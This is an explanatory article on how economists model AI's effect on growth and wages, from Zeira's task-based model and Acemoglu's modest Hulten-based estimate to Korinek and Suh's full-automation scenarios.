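# How Economists' Assumptions About AI Changed After Large Language Models

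## How growth models treated automation before 2022

Economists had long modeled machines taking over tasks from workers, and they mostly treated artificial intelligence (AI) as another form of this automation. That began to change after late 2022, when the chatbot ChatGPT made large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) familiar to the public. Some economists began to model what would happen if AI could do nearly all work. Others considered only a limited list of tasks and found small gains. Published forecasts of the extra growth from AI now range from less than 0.1 to more than 20 percentage points a year. Much of that gap comes from a few assumptions about which tasks machines can do and how much the remaining tasks hold back the rest of the economy. Economists had already written down most of those assumptions before 2022.

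### Output, capital and labor

A growth model is a set of equations for how much an economy produces and why that amount changes. Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Labor is the work people do, and capital is the stock of machines, buildings and software they use. Output can rise even when labor and capital don't, because people find better methods. Economists track this with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined.

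Workers receive a fraction of the income from production, called the labor share, and the owners of capital receive the rest, called the capital share. In rich countries the capital share has stayed near one-third, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) report in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of the field.

Economists call it automation when a machine takes over a task, and augmentation when a worker keeps the task but does it faster with a machine's help. Nearly all the models that follow are about automation. An economy can use its output to build more capital but not to make more workers, so automating a task moves it from labor, which grows slowly, to capital, which can grow as fast as the economy.

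### Zeira's model and its trouble with history

In a task-based model, output comes from many separate tasks, and either labor or capital does each one. Joseph Zeira's 1998 paper *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* contains an early and very simple example. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate it as follows. One unit of labor produces one unit of any task that machines cannot yet do. Once machines can do a task, one unit of capital produces one unit of it instead. Output is the product of all the tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If firms spread capital and labor sensibly, the whole thing collapses to

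Y = A × K^β × L^(1−β)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, A is TFP, and β is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance.

If people invest a constant fraction of output, then in the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, and output per worker grows at g_A/(1−β), where g_A is the growth rate of TFP. The formula divides by 1−β because higher TFP raises output, part of the extra output is invested in new machines, and those machines raise output again. This feedback is stronger when machines do more of the tasks.

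With one-third of tasks automated and TFP growing at 1.33 percent a year, output per worker in this model grows at 2 percent. Raising the automated share of tasks, β, to two-thirds doubles that growth rate to 4 percent. The capital share equals β, so it doubles too.

The United States has not followed Zeira's model, in which automation should raise the growth rate and the capital share together. Automation has been under way since the spinning jenny, yet both measures were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who described them around 1960. More recent departures from this pattern don't fit the model either. Aghion and colleagues describe a United States with a high capital share and relatively slow growth.

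### New tasks as a counterweight

One correction to earlier models came from *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016). In its model, only people can do some tasks, while either people or machines can do others, and firms use whichever is cheaper for the second group. Suppose an insurance clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten claims an hour, which comes to $3 a claim. A machine that costs $20 an hour and processes eight claims an hour costs $2.50 a claim, so the firm uses the machine. If the clerk's wage fell to $20, the clerk would cost $2 a claim and the firm would switch back. Firms in the model therefore automate a task only when a machine can do it and wages are high enough to make the machine cheaper.

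When machines take over a task, the displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. But cheaper production also makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the work people still do. Which effect is larger depends on how much money the machines save. If they are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, they still displace those workers but add almost nothing to output.

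Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the historical puzzle by arguing that research also creates tasks. Researchers can look for ways to automate old work or for new, more complex work in which people have the advantage. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labor becomes cheaper, and inventing new uses for it becomes more profitable. If the two kinds of research keep pace with each other, β stays constant even though automation continues, so growth and the capital share stay constant too.

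The capital share in this model stays constant only if new labor-intensive tasks keep arriving, as an article from BBVA OpenMind points out. They did arrive in the past. Web developers and data scientists, for example, do jobs that nobody had a century ago. Whether new tasks will keep arriving is harder to say. In the September 2025 revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so a machine with all of them could do any new task as soon as somebody thought of it. That seems right, and it means that new tasks protect workers only while machines lack some human ability.

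### How easily one task replaces another

The other repair depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other.

Consider a clinic with two tasks, reading scans and examining patients. At first it does one unit of each task, spends half its budget on each, and produces one unit of care. Then a machine multiplies the number of scans the clinic can read, while the number of examinations stays the same. Under the standard formula, in which σ is constant, the clinic's output of care rises as follows.

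| σ | Care with 10 times the scans | Care with 100 times the scans | Scans' share of spending at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 76% |

When σ is zero, the clinic needs its tasks in fixed proportion, so extra scans add nothing to output. When σ is 0.5, extra scans raise output but can at most double it. Examinations have become a bottleneck, a task that limits total output because other tasks cannot replace it. When σ is 1 or higher, extra scans can raise output without limit.

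The last column matters just as much. When σ is below 1, a task that becomes abundant also becomes so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their budget on it. Trammell and Korinek use the example of food, which does not substitute well for other goods, so people spent a smaller share of their income on it as it became plentiful. Factory goods substitute very well for handmade ones, and people spent a larger share on them as they became plentiful.

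In Zeira's formula, σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals 1, so automated tasks keep the same share of spending however cheap they become. A larger β, the fraction of tasks automated, therefore always means a larger capital share.

### Steady growth with ever more automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones set σ below 1 and left out the new tasks. They first circulated the model as a working paper in October 2017, and later economists have borrowed from it heavily. It draws on William Baumol's 1967 observation, usually called the cost disease, that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while sectors that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth then depends on what is essential and hard to improve.

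In the model there is a continuous range of equally important tasks. Machines do a fraction β of them and people do the rest. Capital spreads evenly over the machines' tasks, so each gets K/β, and labor spreads evenly over the others, so each gets L/(1−β). Aghion and colleagues write the result with a parameter ρ, which equals (σ−1)/σ. In terms of σ, output is

Y = A × [β^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

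At σ = 0.5, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income simplifies to [β/(1−β)]² divided by K/L. More automation raises β, which raises this ratio, as in Zeira's model. But as people accumulate capital, K/L rises, the tasks done by machines become cheaper, and the ratio falls.

These forces can cancel. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, say 1 percent, they will do about 63 percent of all tasks after a century and 95 percent after three centuries. The same number of workers is concentrated on fewer tasks, so halving the number of human tasks doubles the labor on each one. It also halves the weight of those scarce tasks in total output. With plentiful capital and σ at 0.5, each halving therefore quadruples what the economy can produce, and automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives long-run growth of about 2 percent.

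In the simulation that Aghion and colleagues ran, the capital share starts at zero, rises, and levels off around one-third. Workers end up with about two-thirds of the income even though they do a vanishing fraction of the tasks, because those tasks limit total output and are therefore expensive. A short calculation gives the same result. If the economy invests 21 percent of output, loses 5 percent of its capital each year to wear, and grows at 2 percent, the capital stock settles at three times annual output. At σ = 0.5, the capital share is then exactly one-third.

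Automation in this model therefore affects total output as if there were more workers. Economists call such technology "labor-augmenting", which can mislead because the term suggests machines that help individual workers. In the model, machines have taken over most tasks, leaving people concentrated on the few that remain. Automating another task raises output only if capital is plentiful enough that each machine task already has more capital than each human task has labor.

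Unlike Zeira's model, this one shows how steady growth, a stable capital share and continual automation could have coexisted over the last two centuries, but only under narrow conditions. One is that automation can't go too fast. In the example above, if machines took over 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1 percent, the economy could not build capital quickly enough to keep up, and the capital share would rise toward 100 percent.

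A more awkward condition for steady growth is that automation has to be the only kind of technical progress. In reality, machines also get better at tasks they already do, as when farm equipment progressed from the plow to the tractor, then to the combine harvester and GPS tracking. When Aghion and colleagues added general technical progress of 2 percent a year and chose the path of automation that holds the capital share constant, growth sped up decade after decade. In general, they found that growth, the capital share, or both tend to drift upward. Alternating thirty years of automation with thirty-year pauses brought the results closer to the American record, though they present that simulation as highly stylized. They also say that economists do not know enough to specify how fast β rises. The model is better read as a proof that steady growth is possible than as evidence that it will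 continue.

### Full automation as a limiting case

In the steady-growth path above, β gets ever closer to 1 and never reaches it. Aghion and colleagues also asked what happens if it does. From the day machines can do every task, output is Y = A × K. Labor no longer limits anything, and growth becomes

g_Y = g_A + s × A − δ

where s is the fraction of output invested and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Take the same illustrative numbers as before, with A equal to 1. Growth jumps from 2 percent a year to 16 percent, even with no further technical progress. If machines then improve by 2 percent a year, A doubles in about 35 years, and growth by that point is 39 percent. Economists in this literature usually call anything above 30 percent explosive. The growth rate keeps rising without limit, although output is finite at every date. (Aghion and colleagues also applied their model to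 research itself, where automation can produce still faster acceleration.)

With σ below 1, automating nearly all tasks therefore differs in kind from automating all of them. If any fixed fraction of tasks stays with people, labor eventually becomes the bottleneck and growth does not explode. At σ = 0.5 and with A fixed, an economy with half its tasks automated can never produce more than four times what the same workers would produce with no machines. With 99 percent automated, the ceiling is ten thousand times. An economy far below that ceiling could still grow very fast for decades before the last 1 percent of tasks slowed it down.

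In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus used economic data to test for six signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as a sharp and lasting increase in economic growth. One sign was accelerating productivity growth, but productivity growth was slowing. Another was that the share of income going to capital should be heading toward 100 percent. Taken together, the six tests pointed to no singularity before 2100, according to a forum summary titled *Are we approaching the singularity?*.

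These tests are good at detecting a gradual change but less useful for a sudden one. In the steady-growth path of Aghion, Jones and Jones, machines could do 95 percent of all tasks while the capital share stayed at one-third and growth at 2 percent. The capital-share test would detect no change in that economy, even shortly before machines learned the last tasks. The tests therefore show that no break had begun by the time Nordhaus wrote, but they provide little evidence about how close the technology was.

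By 2020 there was enough of this work to survey. Trammell and Korinek collected models in which AI lowers growth, raises it permanently, or makes it accelerate without limit, and models in which wages collapse or soar. They noted that real economies would eventually run into limits such as land or energy. They also opened with a cautionary example, the 1960 prediction by AI pioneer Herbert Simon that machines would soon replace all human labor.

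Trammell and Korinek found that most of the literature on AI at the time covered its most immediate and moderate effects, such as small changes in output or job losses in particular industries over the next few decades. Of the many reviews by consulting firms and governments, the boldest they found was from Accenture, whose most radical scenario was a doubling of growth rates in developed countries by 2035. They thought some of the usual methods were bound to produce small estimates. They wrote that estimating AI's importance from the money spent on developing it is like estimating the importance of the atomic bomb from the cost of the Manhattan Project, and that comparing AI with broadband rules out in advance the possibility that it is more like the Industrial Revolution.

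The successive versions of Trammell and Korinek's survey show fairly well what changed afterward. In the October 2023 abstract, they wrote that AI "may be transformative", meaning that it may end stable growth, the stable labor share, or both. They begin the September 2025 revision with the possibility that systems able to automate essentially all work will arrive soon. The revision's central equations are still recognizably those of Aghion, Jones and Jones, but economists had begun to quantify the case where β reaches 1. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 paper in which Korinek and Donghyun Suh fit a similar production function to macroeconomic data and then modeled machines taking over the last human task at a definite date.

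## Estimates that hold the set of automatable tasks fixed

In April 2024, a month after Korinek and Suh published their model of full automation, Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who had worked with Restrepo on new tasks, circulated *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year, if it affected only the tasks it already seemed able to do. Many of the other modest forecasts use his formula or something close to it.

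### From Hulten's theorem to four factors

Acemoglu started from Hulten's theorem, which carries the name of the economist Charles Hulten. For small changes, the economy-wide productivity gain is the sum of each task's cost saving, weighted by that task's share of spending. Suppose an economy spends $10 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 20 percent cheaper. Everything the economy used to buy for $100 now costs $98, which frees 2 percent of its labor and capital to produce something else. In symbols,

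TFP gain ≈ s₁ × c₁ + s₂ × c₂ + …

where s is a task's share of spending and c is the fraction by which its cost falls.

This sum leaves out the elasticity of substitution, σ, which determined almost the entire result in the clinic example, because substitution adds little when cost savings are small. Buyers do use more of a task when it gets cheaper. But the last dollar they spent on bookkeeping was already worth about as much to them as the last dollar they spent on anything else, so moving a few dollars around gains them very little. The extra gain from substitution grows roughly with the square of the cost saving, so it is negligible when a task becomes 1 percent cheaper but not when it becomes 90 percent cheaper.

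The theorem also requires the freed bookkeepers to find other work that is about as productive. If they stay unemployed, the economy loses part of the gain.

To apply this to AI, Acemoglu used one average saving for all the tasks that AI affects. The sum then reduces to the affected share of the economy times the average saving, and he split each of those in two. AI affects a task if the task is exposed, meaning that raters judge AI could do it or speed it up substantially, and if using AI on it is also profitable. The saving applies only to the labor part of a task's cost, so he multiplied it by the labor share. This gives

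TFP gain = exposed share × share profitable to automate × cost saving × labor share

With Acemoglu's numbers, AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy within ten years (0.20 × 0.23) and saves 14.4 percent of the total cost of the affected tasks (0.27 × 0.535). Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.66 percent. An earlier draft had 0.71 percent, which the formula gives with a labor share of 0.57.

### Where Acemoglu's inputs came from

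All the inputs date from 2023 and early 2024. The exposed share comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They had raters judge whether a large language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in a US government database of occupations. The exposed tasks came to 19.9 percent of the economy. This figure includes both tasks that AI would take over and tasks that people would do faster with its help, so the formula measures more than automation in the strict sense.

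Exposure measures what AI could do but not whether a firm would save money by using it. To estimate how often it would, Acemoglu used a 2024 study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who chose the field because it had better cost data. At the costs of the time, US firms would have profited from using AI on 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied this figure to every exposed task, including writing and programming, and held it constant for the whole decade.

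The cost saving comes from trials in which some workers received an AI assistant and others did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service workers became 14 percent more productive in their first month with an assistant. Noy and Zhang found a gain of about 40 percent on professional writing tasks. The two gains average 27 percent.

Acemoglu thought that even 0.66 percent was probably too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Resetting a customer's password is easy in this sense, since success is obvious and the same steps nearly always work. Finding the cause of a patient's long-standing cough is hard, because the right action depends on context and nobody may ever learn whether the decision was correct. AI has less to learn from in hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed it would save less on them and lowered his estimate to under 0.53 percent. The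 estimate would fall by that much if, for example, 27 percent of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them as on easy ones.

### The same formula with larger inputs

Two months later, in *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the two versions side by side and lets readers try their own inputs.

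| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the economy | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Aghion and Bunel's best argument is that keeping the profitable share in the second row at 23 percent for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper in that time. A factory that spends $40,000 a year on inspecting parts wouldn't buy a vision system that costs $100,000 a year. But if the system's cost fell by 22 percent a year, the factory would buy it after four years.

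Svanberg and colleagues had calculated that the profitable share would reach about 80 percent within a decade if costs halved every year. Aghion and Bunel considered that rate of decline too fast, partly because doubling a chip's computing power does not halve the cost of each task. They used an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which brings the share to about 50 percent.

For the cost saving, they added a trial by Peng and colleagues in which programmers gained 55.8 percent. Acemoglu had left it out because its task was so narrowly defined. They also used the gain of about 25 percent that customer-service workers reached after a few months, instead of the first month's 14 percent. The three figures average 40 percent.

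Their exposed share of 60 percent is harder to accept. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that compares AI with the abilities an occupation requires rather than the tasks its workers do. Gmyrek and colleagues, who looked at tasks as Acemoglu did, found 18.5 percent in rich countries, close to his figure. An overlap in abilities doesn't show that AI can make a task much cheaper. The 40 percent saving comes from trials on tasks that suited AI well, so multiplying it by the 60 percent share probably overstates the gain.

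The choice of exposure figure matters most because exposure accounts for nearly half of the tenfold gap in proportional terms. With Acemoglu's 20 percent for exposure and Aghion and Bunel's other three inputs, the formula gives 2.3 percent over ten years, or 0.23 percentage points a year. That would have been a reasonable central estimate in 2024, given that evidence.

Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The low end uses the lowest published value for every input, and the high end uses the highest. They calculate the 0.68 they call their median from one chosen set of inputs, so it has no particular probability attached to it.

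Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate that doesn't use the formula. Labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the 1920s and early 1930s, when factories reorganized around electric motors. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent with the spread of computers and the internet. If AI has effects of similar size, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year. This method avoids weak inputs, but the result depends entirely on which precedents are chosen, and they compared AI only with two technologies that had clearly succeeded.

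### Forecasts from banks and public institutions

Forecasts by several institutions also start from a list of exposed tasks. These institutions include the bank Goldman Sachs, the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects their methods and results.

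| Forecast | Method | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Rates work activities by difficulty, then sorts jobs into replaced, assisted and unaffected | 1.5 points of US labor productivity |
| OECD, 2024 | Estimates gains by industry, then combines them in a model of the whole economy | 0.25 to 0.6 points of US TFP |
| OECD, 2025 | Extends the 2024 method to the G7 countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labor productivity where exposure is high |
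| IMF, 2025 | Adapts Acemoglu's formula to Europe, over five years | 0.2 points of productivity |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Multiplies exposure by savings, with gradual adoption | 0.15 points of productivity, on average to 2035 |

Some of these figures measure TFP, and others measure labor productivity, or output per worker. Labor productivity rises more than TFP because firms invest part of the gain in new capital, the same feedback as in Zeira's model. The OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP, for example, correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity. At the same ratio, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points of labor productivity would be about 1 point of TFP.

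Goldman Sachs's forecast also starts later, covering the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI. Its economists noted that earlier productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. Acemoglu's ten years began in 2024, so both forecasts could turn out to be right.

The OECD economists added two effects that the four-factor formula leaves out. Cheaper legal or financial services lower costs for the industries that buy them, which adds to the gain. But Baumol's cost disease reduces it, because AI raises productivity more slowly in some industries than in others. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), an updated version covering 65 US industries, raised the top of the range to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

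Penn Wharton forecasts a small effect even though it treats 40 percent of the economy as exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's share. Like Acemoglu, it assumes that only 23 percent of the exposed work is profitable to automate, so AI affects only about a tenth of the economy. The IMF economists also used the 23 percent figure, which comes from a study of computer vision. At least three widely quoted forecasts for AI in general therefore depend on that one study.

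### What the formula leaves out

Penn Wharton also projected further ahead than the others. It forecast that AI would raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The gains level off because the forecast assumes a fixed list of tasks that AI can automate, so growth returns to its old rate once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable.

The formula does not account for AI learning to do tasks that raters in 2023 thought it could not do. It also omits new tasks, although Acemoglu's earlier work made them central to the history of automation. He left them out partly because some may do harm, such as producing manipulative advertising, which counts toward GDP but leaves people worse off.

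Acemoglu's calculation also holds the saving on each task constant. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and AI does it for $73, a saving of 27 percent. If the cost of AI then falls by 20 percent a year, after five years AI does the task for $24, a saving of 76 percent. The calculation includes only the 27 percent saving. This may be roughly right for augmentation, where the worker's wage remains the main cost, but it probably misses most of the gain from automation.

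The four-factor formula also leaves out faster research. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, and then its effect on growth faded. A technology that leads to many further inventions, or that improves research itself, can raise growth for much longer. The formula counts only the first kind of effect. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it excludes AI's help in producing ideas, but that weak competition among AI companies could instead make it too high. Acemoglu acknowledged that AI might change science but thought large effects unlikely within ten years.

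In *Machines of Mind*, a 2023 article, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek made a rough estimate of what faster innovation could add to output. They assumed that AI makes mental work 30 percent more productive and that such work is 60 percent of the economy, which gives an 18 percent gain over ten years. They then added one percentage point of growth a year for faster innovation, an illustrative figure not estimated from data. Together, the two effects nearly double output over twenty years, compared with a rise of 33 percent without AI.

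An extreme case shows how much these omissions matter. If AI profitably did every task and reduced all labor costs to zero, the formula would give a gain of 57 percent with a labor share of 0.57, or about 4.6 percent a year for ten years. Under the same assumption, growth in the example based on Aghion, Jones and Jones jumped to 16 percent a year. The formula counts a single saving on what the economy already produces and leaves out the effect of using output to build more of the machines that do the work.

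### Does the formula fail for large changes?

Critics correctly object that Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, while AI may bring large ones. How much this matters depends on how large the changes are. The table compares the four-factor formula with an exact calculation for three cases: Acemoglu's inputs, Aghion and Bunel's, and a much more powerful AI. σ is constant, as in the clinic example, but here labor and capital can move freely between tasks, so output rises even when σ is zero.

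| Tasks that AI affects | Formula | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% of spending, 14.4% cheaper | 0.66% | 0.67% | 0.69% | 0.72% | 0.78% |
| 30% of spending, 23% cheaper | 6.8% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| 60% of spending, 90% cheaper | 54% | 117% | 188% | 298% | 540% |

With Acemoglu's inputs, the formula is accurate enough for practical purposes, whatever the value of σ. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, its estimate is a little low. The formula is badly wrong only in the last row, where it gives less than half the true gain even when tasks do not substitute for each other at all. The mathematics of the theorem therefore cannot explain why some economists forecast much larger gains than Acemoglu does. They must disagree with him about the inputs or about what he left out.

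An economist could instead overstate the total gain by reapplying the formula each year with the original spending shares. This would happen if σ is below 1, because the tasks that became cheaper would take up less and less of the budget.

### Early inputs and the defense of a ten-year forecast

The other main objection is that the inputs describe early models. Raters judged exposure in 2023, and the three trials tested assistants that made suggestions to a worker. Since then AI companies have released agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. According to MIT News, Acemoglu himself told the Washington Post in July 2026 that there had been "an acceleration" around the turn of the year, and that agents were much better at coding and other simple mental tasks.

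Acemoglu's estimates have hardly changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, an interview for Fortune, reports that he still expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent over a decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks and GDP rising by 1 or 1.5 percent. Aghion and Bunel also repeated their 2024 figures in a later newspaper article, *Ignore the doomsayers*.

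Acemoglu defends his forecast by saying that it covers only a decade, which is a short time. In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he argues that AI is still far from reliable enough to take over whole jobs and that organizations need time to change how they work. He gives the example of the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers gained little from the technology for about twenty years because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems. He expects AI to be able to fully replace less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years.

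This is a good reason to leave out new sciences and new industries, which probably take longer than a decade to affect total output. But it does not support the 23 percent well, because ten years is plenty of time for AI to become cheaper, and it already has. The ten-year window has also moved. In 2024 he expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks by about 2034, and his essay gives a similar figure for 2036. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer one counts only work that AI could replace completely, but forecasters would normally bring dates forward if AI progress sped up.

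So far, national statistics are compatible with his forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small and that the recent pickup in US productivity probably has earlier causes. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year had arrived evenly since mid-2024, productivity would now be about 1.7 percent higher, which economists might notice. But few people expect the gains to arrive evenly. Aghion and Bunel point out that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, so small effects in the first few years are weak evidence about how large the effects will be in the tenth year.

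Data on how people use AI point to larger gains. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic applied the same task-based framework to records of what people do with Claude and estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. These records are more recent than the 2023 trials and cover many more kinds of work. But they come from people who chose to use Claude, presumably on tasks where they expected it to help, so they probably overstate the gain on an average task. The choice of inputs still matters as much as it did in 2024. Using a similar formula, the scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) give gains of between 0.7 and 14 percent over six years.

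AI could have a large effect on workers even if it raises productivity only a little. In Acemoglu's work with Restrepo, machines that are only slightly cheaper than people still displace them. Newsroom America's *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026) reports that CBS listed Acemoglu among economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade on the present course. That warning is hard to reconcile with his expectation that AI will replace less than 5 percent of work completely. If unemployment started at 4 percent, tripling it would put another 8 percent of the workforce out of work.

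Acemoglu does not rule out very large productivity gains from automation, but he told Lichtenberg that to get them "we really, really need something close to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people perform. He doubts that AI companies are close to building it.

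## Models in which AI comes to perform every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) worked out how AGI would affect output and wages. They used the production function of Aghion, Jones and Jones, with σ below 1, and made β, the share of tasks that machines do, depend on progress in computing.

### Ranking tasks by the computing they need

The tasks in this model are much smaller than those in Acemoglu's calculation. The government database behind his exposure figure lists teaching economic theory as a single task. Korinek and Suh break it into pieces, such as recalling a theory, preparing slides, answering a question and reading the expressions on students' faces. They assume that the list of these small tasks never changes and that new jobs only combine them in new ways. Prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI models), for example, is a new job, but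 it consists of deciding on a goal, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before. Korinek and Suh therefore leave out the new tasks that protected workers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

They then rank the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by compute, the computing power a machine needs for each one. This ranking differs from one based on how hard people find the tasks. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but takes a computer a great many operations, while adding up a column of numbers takes it almost none.

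An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can do at a given time. Only people can do tasks more complex than that. Korinek and Suh assume that the index grows at a constant percentage rate and do not model the investment that pays for this growth. As support, they cite Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, and the compute used to train leading AI systems, which had doubled roughly every six months over the previous decade.

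How much work each advance automates depends on how human tasks are spread along the scale. In the bounded case, the brain's finite computing capacity limits how complex human tasks can be. A steadily rising index must eventually pass the most complex one. In the unbounded case, task complexity has no limit, so some tasks always remain for people. This case can also represent work that society reserves for people, such as judging court cases or leading worship.

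### When labor stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5, and the production function then simplifies to

Y = A / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L]

In any task that machines can do, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labor. Labor is scarce as long as each machine task has more capital than each human task has labor. People then do only the tasks that machines cannot, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. Further automation spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates workers in fewer. When K/L equals β/(1−β), each human task has as much labor as each machine task has capital, and workers no longer earn more than capital. Beyond that point, some workers return to tasks that machines could do, and a worker and a unit of capital both earn A.

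With ten units of capital per worker, labor stops being scarce when machines do 10/11 of all tasks, or 91 percent, whatever the value of σ. Bottlenecks therefore make wages very high before that point but don't delay it.

The table applies the formula to the paper's parameter values. At the start, the wage is 100 and machines do 61 percent of tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with the starting capital | Wage with 10 times the capital | Wage with 100 times the capital |
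|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 209 | 230 |
| 70% | 83 | 317 | 387 |
| 80% | 44 | 490 | 832 |
| 90% | 36 | 468 | 2,577 |
| 99% | 36 | 36 | 716 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Automation lowers wages from the beginning if nobody builds more machines, but if capital is plentiful, it raises wages for a long time before lowering them. In every row but the last, enough capital makes workers better off than they were at the start. In the last row, the amount of capital makes no difference because workers compete with machines at every task.

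### The race between automation and capital

Wages depend on whether the economy builds machines as fast as new tasks become automatable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Accumulating capital takes time because it uses output that households would otherwise consume.

In the unbounded case, the race has three possible outcomes, depending on the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With the paper's parameter values, the capital stock can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year. At 5 percent they grow by 10 percent, and at 9 percent they grow by 18 percent, the fastest rate possible. Up to that 9 percent rate, capital keeps pace, and faster automation is better for workers.

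When machines take over between 9 and 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, capital growth starts to lag behind automation. At 15 percent, wages grow by only 6 percent a year. Output grows faster than that, so the labor share shrinks toward zero. (The paper gives the limit as one, apparently by mistake.) Above 18 percent, capital grows too slowly to keep up with automation, and wages fall to A even though some tasks always remain for people.

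Labor is scarce at 99 percent automation only if there are more than 99 units of capital per worker, and at 99.9 percent only if there are more than 999. In the bounded case, this requirement goes to infinity by a fixed date, so no saving rate can keep up with it. Wages therefore collapse somewhat before machines can perform the last task, and a policy that only encourages saving could not prevent the collapse.

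### The scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulated four paths. All of them start with a labor share of 66 percent.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | What happens to output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Fall by 1 percent a year, forever | Both grow by about 2 percent a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Reach zero in year 20 | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; output growth settles at 18 percent a year |
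| Full automation in 5 years | Reach zero in year 5 | Wages collapse after about 3 years; output takes off sooner |
| Burst of automation | Fall fast at first, then slowly, forever | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the 20-year case, machines take over about 2 percent of all tasks each year, five times the initial rate under business as usual. In the 5-year case, they take over about 8 percent a year. Wages fall by nearly two-thirds, to 36 on the scale of the table above, while output doubles about every four years. This growth is fast but below 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

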